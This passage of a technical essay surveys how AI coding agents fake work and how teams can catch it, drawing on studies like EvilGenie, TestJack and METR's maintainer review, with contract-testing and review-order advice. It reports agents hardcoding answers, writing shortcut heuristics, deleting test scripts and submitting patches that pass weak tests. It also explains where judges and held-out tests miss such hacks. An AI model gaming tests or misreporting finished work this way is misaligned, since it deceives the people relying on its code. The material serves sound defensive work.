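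You can see that something is wrong without knowing the right price for 13 kg. However, real tariffs also jump at weight limits, so a single jump proves little. A price that falls as the parcel gets heavier, or an identical default on every side, is much more suspicious. The check doesn't help with the other versions, because the bare constant stays at 7.90 and the invented formula rises smoothly from 13.90 to 14.50.

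### Three detectors compared in EvilGenie

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) compared held-out tests with other detectors of cheating. The researchers took 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest tasks, and made cheating easy. Each agent had ten minutes to work in a folder with the problem statement, a solution template, a file of test cases and the script that ran them, and it could read and edit all four files. The researchers had held out a random 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten, without telling the agent.

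They tested three commercial agents: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nine problems were *ambiguous*, for example because the tests accepted only one of several correct answers. On the other 145, the submissions broke down as follows:

| | Codex | Claude Code | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | 77.2% | 42.1% | 58.6% |
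| Honest but wrong | 21.4% | 35.2% | 37.2% |
| Hardcoded answers | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Heuristic solution | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Changed or deleted the test files | 0% | 0% | 4.1% |

A *heuristic solution* has some real logic but doesn't solve the general problem. For example, it might compute correct answers for small inputs and return 0 for all large ones. Gabor and colleagues classify this as misaligned behaviour but not as reward hacking. The fixed 0 is a substitution under the definition used here.

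Hardcoding was much more common on the ambiguous problems. There were only nine of these, and Codex hardcoded four (44.4%), Claude Code three (33.3%) and Gemini CLI two (22.2%). This suggests that an agent is more likely to hardcode an answer when it can't find an honest way to pass.

The researchers compared three detectors and read every submission that any of them flagged.

**Held-out tests** flag a submission that passes all the visible tests but fails at least one hidden test. They flagged 14 submissions across all the problems. Seven were reward hacks and three were heuristic solutions. The other four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case, and each failed only one hidden test.

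On the unambiguous problems, no hardcoded solution passed the held-out tests. Heuristic solutions did much better. Six of Claude Code's heuristic solutions passed all the visible tests, and three of those also passed the held-out tests. The held-out tests were a random sample of the same suite, so if few tests in the suite broke the shortcut, few of the held-out ones did either. A team that holds out some of its shipping tests has the same problem if none of the tests involves an island.

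**Test-file edit detection** reports any change to the test cases or the test script. In this experiment, it flagged only Gemini CLI, which edited the script once and deleted it several times after passing, apparently to tidy up. The submitted solutions were correct in all of these cases, and the check found no substituted code, but it is still worth having.

**Language-model judges** read the problem statement and the final solution, without the test cases. Gabor and colleagues compared seven judges with the human verdicts on the 308 submissions from Codex and Claude Code, 12 of which were reward hacks:

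| Judge | False alarms, unambiguous | Misses, unambiguous | False alarms, ambiguous | Misses, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

GPT-5's overall false-positive rate was 1%, and it missed 2 of the 12 hacks (16.7%). Both were on a problem that had an incorrect test case, where a judge that can't see the tests may mistake a hardcoded answer for an honest error.

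Held-out tests improved these judges very little, and the researchers dropped the tests when they evaluated more models. Some hardcoded submissions failed the visible tests, so a detector that checks only submissions that pass those tests would miss them. This matters less for a merge gate, which would reject those submissions anyway.

The judges' results probably look better than they would in a real project. People read only the flagged submissions and a few others, so a hack that fooled every detector would count as honest code. Contest solutions are also short and have precise problem statements, which makes them easier to judge than a forty-file diff. Gabor and colleagues cite another benchmark on which judges did substantially worse with real software issues.

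### How often test suites accept wrong fixes

Holding out part of a test suite won't close a gap that the whole suite has. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, measured how common such gaps are in 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real Python issues that professional developers had screened. For each task, a model saw the issue, the tests and the first 30 lines of the correct fix, and tried to write a patch that passed the tests without solving the issue.

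A script then ran each passing patch and the correct fix on the same inputs and compared the results. Claude Sonnet 4 found a passing patch that behaved differently from the correct fix for 22.4% of the tasks. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 found one for an average of 57.8% of the tasks over three runs, or 32.0% when it couldn't see any of the correct fix.

The first version of the paper, from June 2026, gave 28.6% instead of 22.4%. Rajan lowered the figure after finding that three of the 14 supposedly weak tasks had accepted only the correct fix, which the attacker had submitted as a wrong one. This error is easy to overlook in any such audit, because the shortest patch that passes the tests is sometimes correct.

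Rajan's attacker broke 23 of 100 sampled tasks in SWE-bench Pro V2, a benchmark whose maintainers had spent 404 hours on repairs. Several of the successful attacks hardcoded answers for the tested cases. One patch replaced a query rewriter with a table of the 16 tested queries, and another added a security option that rejected only the two arguments in the tests.

These percentages describe what the tests allow when a model is trying to cheat. Rajan examined what agents submit when they are supposed to solve the issue, using 873 patches that had passed their tests and become training data for an open coding agent. A model reviewer judged 60 of them (6.9%) to be wrong fixes. One skipped the path that the test checked. Another checked for the random seeds used in the tests and returned answers from a table. The 6.9% also includes incomplete fixes, such as a registry that loaded 400 of its 589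 entries. Only models judged the patches, and a second model judged more of them to be wrong.

### How TestJack audits one change

TestJack, the system that Yao and colleagues built, writes tests after reading the change, so it can aim them at that change's weak points. It audits *trials*, which are attempts at a benchmark task, that have already passed the official tests. Each task comes with a *reference solution*, a known correct version that is often the fix the project's own developers merged. The audit has five steps:

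1. An agent builds three copies of the project, one with the change, one with the reference solution and one with neither. An official test that passes on the unmodified copy is no evidence for the change, for the same reason as in the revert check.
2. It splits the task description into small testable requirements, typically 15 to 60. For each one, it records whether the official tests cover it and whether the change implements it.
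3. It gathers evidence. It looks for branches in the new code that the tests never run, for colliding literals and special-cased inputs, and for stubs behind the few functions that the tests call. It can also use mutation testing to find behaviour that the tests don't check.
4. For each suspected problem, it writes a test that must pass on the reference solution and fail on the change.
5. A second agent reviews the new tests with the task description as its only authority. It rejects any test that demands something the task didn't ask for.

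A trial is *refuted* if it fails at least one accepted test. Yao and colleagues make an exception when the task only implies a requirement and more than half of the models skipped it. They attribute these failures to the task description.

They ran the audit on successful trials by recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models from five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Passing trials | Refuted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 (43.5%) |
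| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 (7.6%) |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 219 (29.2%) |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 10 (18.2%) |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 15 (53.6%) |
| Total | 4,487 | 1,545 (34.4%) |

Yao and colleagues give examples of trials that contained hardcoded answers or stubs and of trials that overlooked a case. They don't count how many of the 1,545 trials were of each kind, so the 34.4% can't be read as the share of placeholders.

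In one DeepSWE task, a compressed file had to be smaller than another. The agent's code cut bytes off the end until it was, leaving a file that no program could decompress. The official test compared only the lengths. In a task from Open Library, an online book catalogue, the code had to report how many notes it couldn't move because of a conflict. GPT-5.6 Sol's version always reported 1, and the official test contained one conflict. Yao and colleagues caution that the task description mentions "one failure", so the 1 could be an honest misreading.

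Other refuted trials contained unfinished work or ordinary bugs. For the music server Navidrome, the agent wrote code that stored image paths in a database column but never created the column. In a library for web requests, another agent's code sent protected cookies over a type of connection that should not have carried them.

The total also depends heavily on who decides whether a difference is an error. Rajan checked 1,344 passing patches from DeepSWE's public leaderboard and confirmed only 12 as wrong, or 0.9%, compared with TestJack's 43.5% on the same benchmark. The models, trials and benchmark version differed. But 542 of Rajan's patches (40%) behaved differently from the reference on a stated requirement, and two model screens and a stricter review then removed all but 12. Rajan calls the 12 a lower bound. The two audits may therefore have found a similar number of differences but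 classified them very differently.

Yao and colleagues also tried a cheaper variant of the full audit on DeepSWE, SkillsBench and SWE-Marathon. It writes extra tests for each task, then audits up to three randomly chosen trials and runs every confirmed test on all the other trials of that task. The variant found 72.4% of the trials that the full audit had refuted, at 15.4% of the cost. But the full audit also refuted only 49.2% of the trials that the variant refuted, partly because one test based on a vague requirement can wrongly refute dozens of trials.

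The variant cost $4,037, which puts the full audit at about $26,000, or $9 per trial. A team could afford that for a pull request that changes payment code. But a team usually has only one attempt at each task, so it wouldn't save money by sharing tests across attempts.

### Working without a reference solution

The bigger obstacle is step 4, which needs a reference solution. A pull request doesn't come with one. The shop asked an agent to write `shipping_quote` because it didn't already have a correct version.

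Good generated tests are hard to distinguish from bad ones without a reference solution. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write tests to close the gaps in SWE-bench Verified and ran them on the correct fixes. Of the 105 tests with a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on correct code. The causes included wrong import paths and assertions that contradicted the documented behaviour. Newer models may write better tests, but as with model-written properties, a single failure is not enough reason to block a merge.

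Asking another model to check the tests was not a good substitute for running them. Rajan used a model to judge whether each new test would catch a particular wrong patch. Rajan could check 61 of the "yes" answers by running the test, and 30 of those were wrong.

When the auditing agent has no trusted reference, Yao and colleagues instruct it to use the task description, the project's established behaviour or a small independent implementation.

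**The written specification** is the best source for a new function. As in the property-based tests, it supplies the rule that `shipping_quote` must return the carrier's reply, which exposes the invented formula. But specifications can be vague. TestJack found underspecified requirements in 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks, even though people had written those descriptions specifically for a benchmark. One description introduced a flag for whether a log window follows new entries, but didn't define it for windows with automatic scrolling off. In all 30 audited trials, the agent chose a different meaning from the one in the reference solution. One more sentence in the description would have settled the question, as it would for many requests to agents.

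**The old version** is a good source of expected results for behaviour that the change shouldn't affect. If an agent adds an island surcharge, the gate can send thousands of mainland parcels through the old and new functions and require identical prices. This would catch an agent that replaced a working carrier call with a formula while adding the surcharge. The old version can't supply the right price for an island, and a new function has no old version. If the old code was already a stub, a correct replacement will fail the comparison.

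**An independent second implementation** can check new behaviour. The team gives the task to another agent, preferably one built on a different model, and compares the two functions on many inputs. The second agent shouldn't see the first one's code or the visible tests, or it may copy the same answers. For `shipping_quote`, if the second agent connected the carrier's test server, its prices would differ from the invented formula's on almost every parcel. If it also invented a formula, the prices would probably still differ, and a reviewer would learn that at least one set is made up.

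A difference in behavior alone doesn't show which version is wrong, or whether either is. In Rajan's training data, 530 of the 873 patches behaved differently from the correct fix on some input. Of those, 169 differed on an input that the issue described, and the first reviewer judged 60 of the 169 to be wrong. A gate that reported every difference would raise many false alarms even with a perfect reference. Limiting the comparison to inputs the task mentions would remove most of them.

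Agreement can also be misleading, as with the 30 identical readings of the log-window flag. A second implementation is therefore more useful for choosing which inputs a person should check than for deciding whether to merge. If the two functions return different prices for a 7 kg parcel to Hamburg, someone can ask the carrier for the correct price and add it to the held-out tests.

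## Contract and end-to-end tests of claimed integrations

An agent that finishes `shipping_quote` may report that it has "integrated the carrier's API" (the set of requests the carrier's service accepts). A team can test that claim only if it is precise. Here, it should mean that the right request reaches the carrier's real service and that the reply determines the price the customer sees.

The invented formula neither sends the carrier a request nor uses a reply, and the silent fallback does both only while the carrier responds. A static search for a network call can show that the code is able to send a request. But contract and end-to-end tests run the code and check what it sends and what it does with the reply.

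### Recording a contract and replaying it

A *contract test* checks whether two programs agree on the messages they exchange, without running both at once. The *consumer* sends the request and the *provider* answers it. Pact, an open-source tool for such tests, starts from the consumer's needs:

1. The shop's test describes one exchange: the request it will send and the parts of the response it needs.
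2. Pact starts a local server in place of the carrier, and the test points the shop's real client at it.
3. The server compares the incoming request with the description and sends the described response only if they match.
4. The test checks that the client read the response correctly.
5. Pact saves the exchange in a file, the contract.
6. The carrier's developers replay the request against their own service, and Pact checks that the reply contains at least the parts the shop needs.

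In Python, the first four steps look roughly like this, assuming that the client accepts the server's address as an argument:

```python
from pact import match

def test_price_request(pact):
    (pact.upon_receiving("a price request")
         .with_request("GET", "/price/10115/2")
         .will_respond_with(200)
         .with_body({"price": match.float(7.90)},
                    content_type="application/json"))
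    with pact.serve() as server:
        client = CarrierClient(str(server.url))
        assert client.price(2, "10115") == 7.90
```

Unlike the property-based tests, this test mocks only the carrier's server, so it also checks `CarrierClient` itself. If the agent's `price` method just returns the expected value, 7.90, the test still fails because Pact reports an error when a described request never arrives.

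The test has to use the shop's own client, though. Pact's *Consumer Testing* describes the common mistake of sending the request from the test itself with a general-purpose HTTP library. A test like that would pass even if the shop had no client.

The results can also control releases. A server called the Pact Broker records which consumer and provider versions have passed together, and the `can-i-deploy` command checks those records against the versions in production. In the example from Pact's *Can I Deploy*, provider version 56 is in production. Consumer version 23 has passed with it, so the command returns exit code 0 and the release goes ahead. Consumer version 24 has passed only with provider version 58, so the command returns 1 and stops the release. Teams can also run the command on pull requests, and a changed contract can trigger the provider's tests automatically.

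*Lessons learnt using contract testing in GOV.UK Pay*, a 2019 post about the British government's payment service, describes such a pipeline and a problem with circular dependencies. Some contract changes on the consumer's side broke the provider, so the team had to change and build the provider before the consumer's build could succeed. The team still ran smoke tests, which are short checks of the running system, after each deployment to staging or production.

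### What a passed contract leaves open

The contract test for `CarrierClient` still passes if `shipping_quote` returns the result of the invented formula instead of using the client, because the test only shows that the client and the service agree on the form of their messages. Pact's *Writing Consumer tests* therefore tells teams to send every call through client code that they have tested with Pact, but teams have to enforce this themselves. API Hub's *Compatibility Checks (breaking change detection)*, the documentation of another contract-testing product, warns that the release check can wrongly report "safe" if the contract leaves out some of the consumer's calls.

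An agent can replace a working carrier call with a formula without changing the contract, and the release check would still pass. The broker attaches each result to the contract's content, so according to Pact, an unchanged contract counts as already verified.

The provider can be a stub too. Suppose an agent also writes the shop's own price service. The line `match.float(7.90)` requires only a decimal number, so a service that returns 7.90 for every parcel passes verification. Loose matching is usually good practice because real prices change, but a contract that uses it can't detect a hardcoded price.

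Contract tests don't check side effects either. Pact's *Contract Tests vs Functional Tests* gives the example of a service that accepts new orders. Only the provider's own tests can show that the service saves the orders, so a stub that replies "order created" and stores nothing would meet the contract. A real service can also lose data. If a client sends `lastname` instead of the optional field `surname`, the service will probably ignore it and report success.

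With an outside carrier, the main obstacle is the sixth step, in which the carrier replays the contract. A large carrier is unlikely to do this for one small shop, and Pact's maintainers advise against the tool when the other team won't use it too. Without the replay, the contract contains only the shop's assumptions about the carrier. An agent that gets the API wrong can write the same wrong address into the client and the contract, and the test will pass. Contract tests are much more useful between two services that the same company controls.

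### Stand-ins for the carrier's server

End-to-end tests run the whole program, but they don't necessarily contact outside services. The Google Testing Blog defines them as tests of the entire server stack, from the user's request to the response. One challenge it describes is avoiding network access, because outside servers can be slow or unavailable. A test can therefore run every part of the shop and still get the price from a stand-in. Google's *Test Doubles* recommends adding larger tests that use the real implementation.

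The simplest stand-in is a schema, a formal description of the requests and responses that an API allows. A tool can compare the shop's messages with the schema without contacting anyone. This finds a misspelled field but not a made-up price, because 7.90 is a valid number. Schemas are also often incomplete. Mazhar, Alam and colleagues found in *Fidelity of Cloud Emulators* that the published schema for Microsoft's Azure Blob storage sets limits on the values of only 59% of its parameters and doesn't describe how the service behaves.

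Recorded responses are more realistic. A tool saves the carrier's replies once and plays them back in later tests. Google's engineers point out that the recordings go stale and that dates or random values may differ on each run. For a merge gate, I think a recording is evidence only if it came from the carrier. An agent can make up a file of replies, so continuous integration should make the recordings.

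If the team can get a copy of the other program, it can test against the real software in a *container*, an isolated package that runs on the test machine. This works well for a database such as PostgreSQL, but the carrier doesn't give customers a copy of its pricing system. Teams can't get copies of cloud services either, so many use emulators, programs that imitate a service locally. Mazhar and colleagues sent the same calls to two popular emulators and to the real services. Of 255 API operations, 94 (37%) behaved differently. Azure's emulator, for example, accepted an upload from a badly formatted address that the real service rejected. Five of the ten open-source projects they examined had tests whose results depended on whether they ran against the emulator or the real service. In one project, DurableTask, this affected 78% of the tests.

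Many companies also offer a *sandbox*, a test version of their own service. It can check the shop's login and message format, but the prices may be placeholders:

| Service | What its test environment returns |
|---|---|
| FedEx | a predefined rate that stays the same when the addresses change |
| Shippo, which connects shops to many carriers | sometimes placeholder rates, because test logins don't always contact the carrier |
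| Amazon Shipping, in an announced upgrade | rates that depend on the parcel's size, weight and destination |

The correct `shipping_quote` might therefore appear to return a constant in FedEx's sandbox, so it could fail a test that 30 kg costs more to ship than 1 kg. FedEx's *API Sandbox Virtualization Customer Education* explains that these replies can be recognised by the alert they carry. Shippo's *Sandbox testing* recommends a live login for testing real rates. Amazon's upgrade would suit the shop's price tests better if the calculated rates match the live ones.

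### Four tests that are hard to fake

A fake carrier integration can easily return a believable price, but it is harder to fake an error when the carrier is unreachable, or a number that the test has just chosen.

**Cut the network and require failure.** The gate runs the test in a container without a network connection, which Docker, a common container tool, allows with the option `--network none`:

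```python
def test_no_price_without_the_carrier():
    with pytest.raises(requests.ConnectionError):
        shipping_quote(2, "10115")
```

With the network blocked, the correct function raises an error because it can't get a price. The invented formula still returns 7.90, and so does the silent fallback, because its fake client has a recorded price for this parcel. The test should check for the specific error expected, since a loud stub or a typo also makes a function fail. If the program needs a database, the team can block only the carrier's address instead of the whole network.

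If a shop wants a backup rate when the carrier is down, the test should require exactly that rate and a log entry, so staff can tell how often customers receive it.

**The integration should fail when given a wrong password.** This time the network works, but the carrier should reject the request. The test catches code that only checks whether the carrier's public website is online. It also works in FedEx's sandbox, which requires a valid login even though its rates are predefined. A matching test with the right password has to succeed, because a client that never logs in correctly would also pass the wrong-password test.

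**Send a random value through the program.** For a price, the gate can run a small server that plays the carrier and makes up a new number each time:

```python
import json, random, threading
from http.server import BaseHTTPRequestHandler, HTTPServer

def test_price_comes_from_the_server(monkeypatch):
    price = random.randint(100, 9999) / 100

    class Reply(BaseHTTPRequestHandler):
        def do_GET(self):
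            self.send_response(200)
            self.end_headers()
            self.wfile.write(json.dumps({"price": price}).encode())

    server = HTTPServer(("localhost", 0), Reply)
    threading.Thread(target=server.serve_forever, daemon=True).start()
    monkeypatch.setenv("CARRIER_URL", f"http://localhost:{server.server_port}")
    assert shipping_quote(2, "10115") == price
```

The example assumes that the client reads the carrier's address from the `CARRIER_URL` setting. If the server generates the value 41.37, code can return it only by reading the reply or guessing correctly. A stub inside `CarrierClient` also fails, because the real client has to send a real request.

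When the program writes data, the test sends a random value through the program and checks that it reaches the external service. Suppose an agent claims to have connected a shop to Stripe, a payment company. The test uses the shop to make a payment with a random order number in Stripe's sandbox, then looks up that number directly in the Stripe account. The lookup must not use the shop's code, because a fake payment client that keeps orders in its own memory would return the right number even though the Stripe account was empty.

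**Reviewers can inspect the outgoing traffic or the vendor's log.** A proxy, a program that forwards network traffic, can record each request. The recording shows whether the shop sent the weight in kilograms or grams. The small server above would not reveal a wrong unit, because it answers every request. The vendor's log is stronger evidence that the request arrived, because the agent's code can't write to it directly.

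The table shows the expected results for the two substitutions and for the version from the static analysis section that calls the carrier but discards the reply:

| Test | Correct function | Invented formula | Silent fallback | Reply discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network cut | passes | fails | fails | passes |
| Wrong password | passes | fails | fails | passes |
| Random price from a local server | passes | fails | passes | fails |
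| Request appears in the traffic | passes | fails | passes | passes |

The network-cut test and the random price together catch all three bad versions, and neither needs an account with the carrier. They don't show that the carrier would accept the request, so the team also needs at least one successful call to the real service or its sandbox. That call should use the same kind of settings as production so it also reveals a missing password.

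### A value with no column to go to

The same round trip finds missing storage. In an April 2026 account, a developer describes reviewing an agent's change to three similar services. Each service had to time a call to an outside API and save the duration in a database. All 1,297 tests passed.

In the third service, the code measured the time and assigned it to the Python object that represented a database row. But the agent hadn't declared the new column or written the *migration*, the script that adds it to an existing database. Python lets a program attach extra values to an object, so the assignment raised no error, and the database library didn't save the value. The tests created fresh databases from the same incomplete declarations, and none of them saved the new value and read it back, so they missed a bug that took three lines to fix.

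The requested behaviour was missing even though nobody had written a fake. The two complete services made the third look finished, which is a good reason to run the round trip separately for every service an agent changes.

The developer built an exercise to show what such a test should check. After a request with a duration of 1,250 milliseconds, the database must contain 1.25 seconds, and a fresh read must return 1,250 milliseconds. Two more requests use durations of 2,750 milliseconds and zero, so code that returns a constant can't pass. A separate program reads the stored rows directly.

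The tests rejected all six faulty versions and accepted a correct version that did the unit conversion differently. One faulty version never committed the row. A check of the original Python object still passed, but the separate reader found no row. Another version lacked the migration and worked with a new database but failed with an existing one, so the test has to start from both. These results show that the tests can catch such faults, but six faults chosen by the tests' own author can't establish a detection rate.

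### How much these tests catch

Researchers don't seem to have published how often any of these tests catch faked integrations in AI-written changes. Hora and Robbes warn that tests agents write with mocks may be less effective at checking real interactions, but they didn't measure this.

*BackendForge* (2026), a benchmark in which AI systems write complete backend services, comes fairly close to the right setup. Its tests check the services only through their HTTP responses. One agent writes the tests from a specification and an API schema, without seeing the service's source code or database files, and a separate agent rejects tests that the visible documents don't support. The same separation would suit a merge gate, although tests limited to HTTP responses would miss a service that keeps its data in memory and loses it on restart.

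*KISS Sorcar* (2026) describes a coding assistant instructed to "Write end-to-end tests only". The reasoning is that a mock-based test often checks which methods the code calls, while an end-to-end test uses real files and database connections and may lead the agent to additional bugs. The instruction seems too strict for a whole project, since small tests are faster and locate faults more precisely. But I would require at least one end-to-end test for a claimed integration, with the expected value chosen outside the agent's change.

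### Running the tests on pull requests

Calling real services makes tests slower and less predictable. HelpMeTest's *Mocking Payment APIs in Unit Tests* estimates that each call to Stripe takes 100 to 500 milliseconds, so 50 tests with one call each would add 5 to 25 seconds. The fees can be small, though a busy project with many test suites would pay more. Mazhar and colleagues ran the 189 storage tests of Orleans, a Microsoft framework, 500 times against Azure. Each run made more than 120,000 calls and cost about 15 cents, for a total of $74.50.

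Rate limits matter mainly for tests with many inputs. According to Stripe's *Rate limits*, a sandbox accepts 25 requests per second and a live account 100. A property test that compares 100 pairs of parcels needs 200 requests, so it would take at least eight seconds at Stripe's sandbox limit. Pull requests tested on the same account share its limit. Exceeding the limit can also trigger a silent fallback, so the test may pass without using the real service.

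Outages cause false alarms, so the gate can send its own simple request to the carrier before the test. If both the request and the test fail, the gate should report the result as unknown and try again later. Old test data also causes problems. Stripe warns that a test card's state can carry over from one test to the next, so each independent scenario should use a different card.

The gate runs code that nobody has reviewed yet, so an agent's change could print a password in a log or send it elsewhere. The pipeline should therefore hold only a sandbox password with few rights, and Stripe's *Sandboxes* recommends a separate sandbox for continuous integration. Recorded responses can also contain passwords and customer data, so a tool should remove both before anyone saves the recordings in the project.

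Asking a carrier for a price changes nothing, so the shop can test that with a live login. Buying a shipping label costs money and is hard to undo, since a refund through Shippo can take up to 14 days. Payment tests belong in the sandbox, where no card network processes the payments. Stripe's service agreement also prohibits live tests with real payment details.

To limit the cost, a team can run the network-cut and random-price tests on every pull request and contact outside services only when a change affects an integration. Mazhar and colleagues built a tool that takes a similar approach to testing with cloud services. It runs tests against an emulator unless they call operations the emulator gets wrong, in which case it uses the real service.

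The gate should choose which tests to run by looking at both the old and new versions of a changed function. If it runs the carrier tests only when the new version can reach `CarrierClient`, an agent that replaces the carrier call with the invented formula will also cause the gate to skip the tests that would have caught the change. For a new function, the gate should go by the request. If the task asked for the carrier's prices, the carrier tests have to run whatever the agent wrote. A nightly run of the full set can catch integrations that broke because the vendor changed something.

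## What human reviewers look for and what they miss

The carrier tests run only if somebody notices that the task called for a carrier. The diff may not show this, because the invented formula doesn't include one. To notice the gap, a reviewer has to compare the code with the request, not just judge whether the code makes sense.

### A reading order that starts from the request

Review tools usually open on the diff, so the reviewer starts with the agent's solution and checks it for mistakes. The invented formula has none, apart from being invented. To find a substitution, it helps to decide what the change must do before looking at any code:

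1. Read the request and any issue it refers to. Leave the agent's own description for later, since it may describe a different task.
2. List the effects the request demands, such as a message sent, a row saved or a number obtained from a particular source.
3. Choose an input that isn't in the tests and trace it through the code to its effect. Ask where each new value on the way comes from.
4. Open every error handler and default, including default arguments and final `else` branches.
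5. Read the tests last. For each effect on the list, look for an assertion that would fail if the effect were missing.

Suppose the request for `shipping_quote` was "show the carrier's current price at checkout". The code must then get the price for this parcel from the carrier and show it to the customer. The request doesn't specify what to show when the carrier's service is down, so the reviewer notes that as a question.

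The reviewer traces a 7 kg parcel to Hamburg through the invented formula. The weight adds 4.20 to the base price of 6.70, Hamburg adds nothing because it isn't an island, and the function returns 10.90. The arithmetic is right, but the function never contacted the carrier, which is the first effect on the list. The reviewer can find this in about a minute without knowing the carrier's prices.

The silent fallback passes the third step because the parcel's data does reach `CarrierClient`. If that class is new, the reviewer should open it and continue the trace to the network request. The fourth step exposes the problem. `except Exception` catches a wrong password or a misspelled method name as well as a timeout, and each of them leads to `FakeCarrierClient`. For any handler, the reviewer can check where the replacement value comes from and whether anyone learns about the error. Here the value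 comes from a test double, and the error goes unreported.

The two original tests check for 7.90 and 13.90, but neither requires a request to the carrier or covers a failed call. A reviewer with the list of effects will notice both gaps, as well as any assertion too weak to fail.

This order follows from how the five versions work. No study seems to have compared it with other ways of reading a change.

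### GitHub's ten-minute review

GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* proposes a ten-minute review. The reviewer first looks at the file list and the size of the diff, then checks for changes that weaken continuous integration and searches for new helpers that duplicate existing code. The reviewer then spends three minutes tracing the most important path from input to output, and uses the last two to check security and require a test that fails on the old behaviour.

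Several of these steps would help with substitutions. A search for duplicates might turn up a working `CarrierClient` that the agent ignored, and a deleted or skipped test is a good reason to stop. But the order doesn't include reading the request, so a reviewer could trace the invented formula from input through calculation to output, check the boundary values and approve it. The test that fails on the old behaviour has the same gaps as the revert check described under mutation testing.

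Most of the guidance is professional advice from a company that sells both a coding agent and an automated reviewer. The company says that large pull requests without a plan correlate with agents abandoning the work, but gives no source. It cites only one study by name, to support its claims that agents' code contains more redundancy and technical debt than people's and that reviewers "feel better about approving it".

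*More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured redundancy using a model that converts each function into a list of numbers representing roughly what it does. Each pull request's score was the highest similarity between any of its new functions and any existing one. The average was 0.287 for agents and 0.153 for people, while conventional measures such as code complexity barely differed. The comparison covers 617 pull requests from a single project, crewAI, so other projects might show a different gap.

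For the second claim, Huang and colleagues ran an emotion classifier on people's review comments in a set of 3,858 Python pull requests. Comments on agents' work showed more neutral language, joy and sadness, while comments on people's work showed more anger, disgust, fear and surprise. The classifier was trained on general English and may misread technical discussion. More importantly, a comment's tone doesn't show how confident the reviewer was in approving the code. Reviewers may see little point in getting angry at a program. Huang and colleagues suggest that plausible code makes reviewers less vigilant, which may be true, but they didn't test it.

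### How much review agents' code gets

A reading order is useful only if somebody reads the change. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, counted reviews in AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests that includes many by coding agents. They examined 33,596 agent pull requests in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. For a fairer comparison, they also looked at the projects that had pull requests from both agents and people:

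| | Agents, all projects | Agents, shared projects | People, shared projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Review by AI agents only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| At least one human reviewer | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |

Of the reviewed agent pull requests, 58.8% had only AI reviewers, 10.1% had only human reviewers and 31.1% had both. AI agents wrote 72% of the review comments.

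In the shared projects, people took part about equally often whether an agent or a person wrote the code. The low overall figure therefore seems to have more to do with the projects than with a decision to accept agents' work without review. But about 26% of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failed check, compared with 2% on people's pull requests. The remaining comments weren't all careful reviews, because Duma and colleagues put "lgtm" (looks good to me) and "thanks" in the same category as technical criticism.

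A missing comment doesn't prove that nobody read the code. In *The Quiet Contributions*, Hasan, Rabbi and Zibran (2026) found that 5,015 of 7,191 agent pull requests in popular Python projects (about 70%) had no comments. By the time of the study, the projects had merged or rejected 4,762 of these. OpenAI's Codex had written 4,557 of those 4,762, and the projects merged 95.7% of the Codex pull requests. Some developers may have read the code in Codex before opening the pull request, which would leave no record on GitHub.

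Hasan and colleagues then measured complexity, linter warnings and security problems before and after each change, and concluded that none of these explained why projects accepted some changes and rejected others. Codex did show one noticeable difference, with 47% of its rejected changes adding linter warnings, compared with 30% of its merged ones. Claude's much smaller group showed the reverse pattern. A stub is short and simple, so these measures wouldn't reveal how many of the merged changes contained one.

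When people do review agents' code, they may spend more time on it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds when reviewing AI-generated code than when reviewing human-written code.

### What maintainers find in code that passes its tests

The best evidence on what careful reviewers catch comes from METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, recruited four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 AI-written pull requests and decide whether they would merge each one. Most of the pull requests had passed SWE-bench Verified's automated tests. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written the code.

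Maintainers also disagree about good human code, so METR included 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The reviewers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%. After this correction, the maintainers' scores still averaged about 24 percentage points below the automated ones. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the AI patches that pass the tests.

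The correction is uncertain because it relies on only 47 patches. The true acceptance rate for human code could easily be 13 points higher or lower, and METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. A model with a 34% acceptance rate could have a corrected score between about 42% and 62%.

It would also be wrong to conclude that half of the patches didn't work. The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection:

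- *Code quality*, for example long-winded code or code that ignores the project's conventions.
- *Breaking other code* while solving the issue.
- *Core functionality*, which means that the patch has bugs or doesn't solve the issue.

A substitution would normally count as a failure of core functionality, together with ordinary bugs.

The mix of problems varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more core failures among its passing patches. Claude Opus 4 had fewer patches that failed the tests and more whose only fault was code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality, and GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models.

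All five models are now old, and current ones may produce fewer failures of either kind. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can usually respond to a review. The maintainers also worked without continuous integration, which may have made some faults harder to spot.

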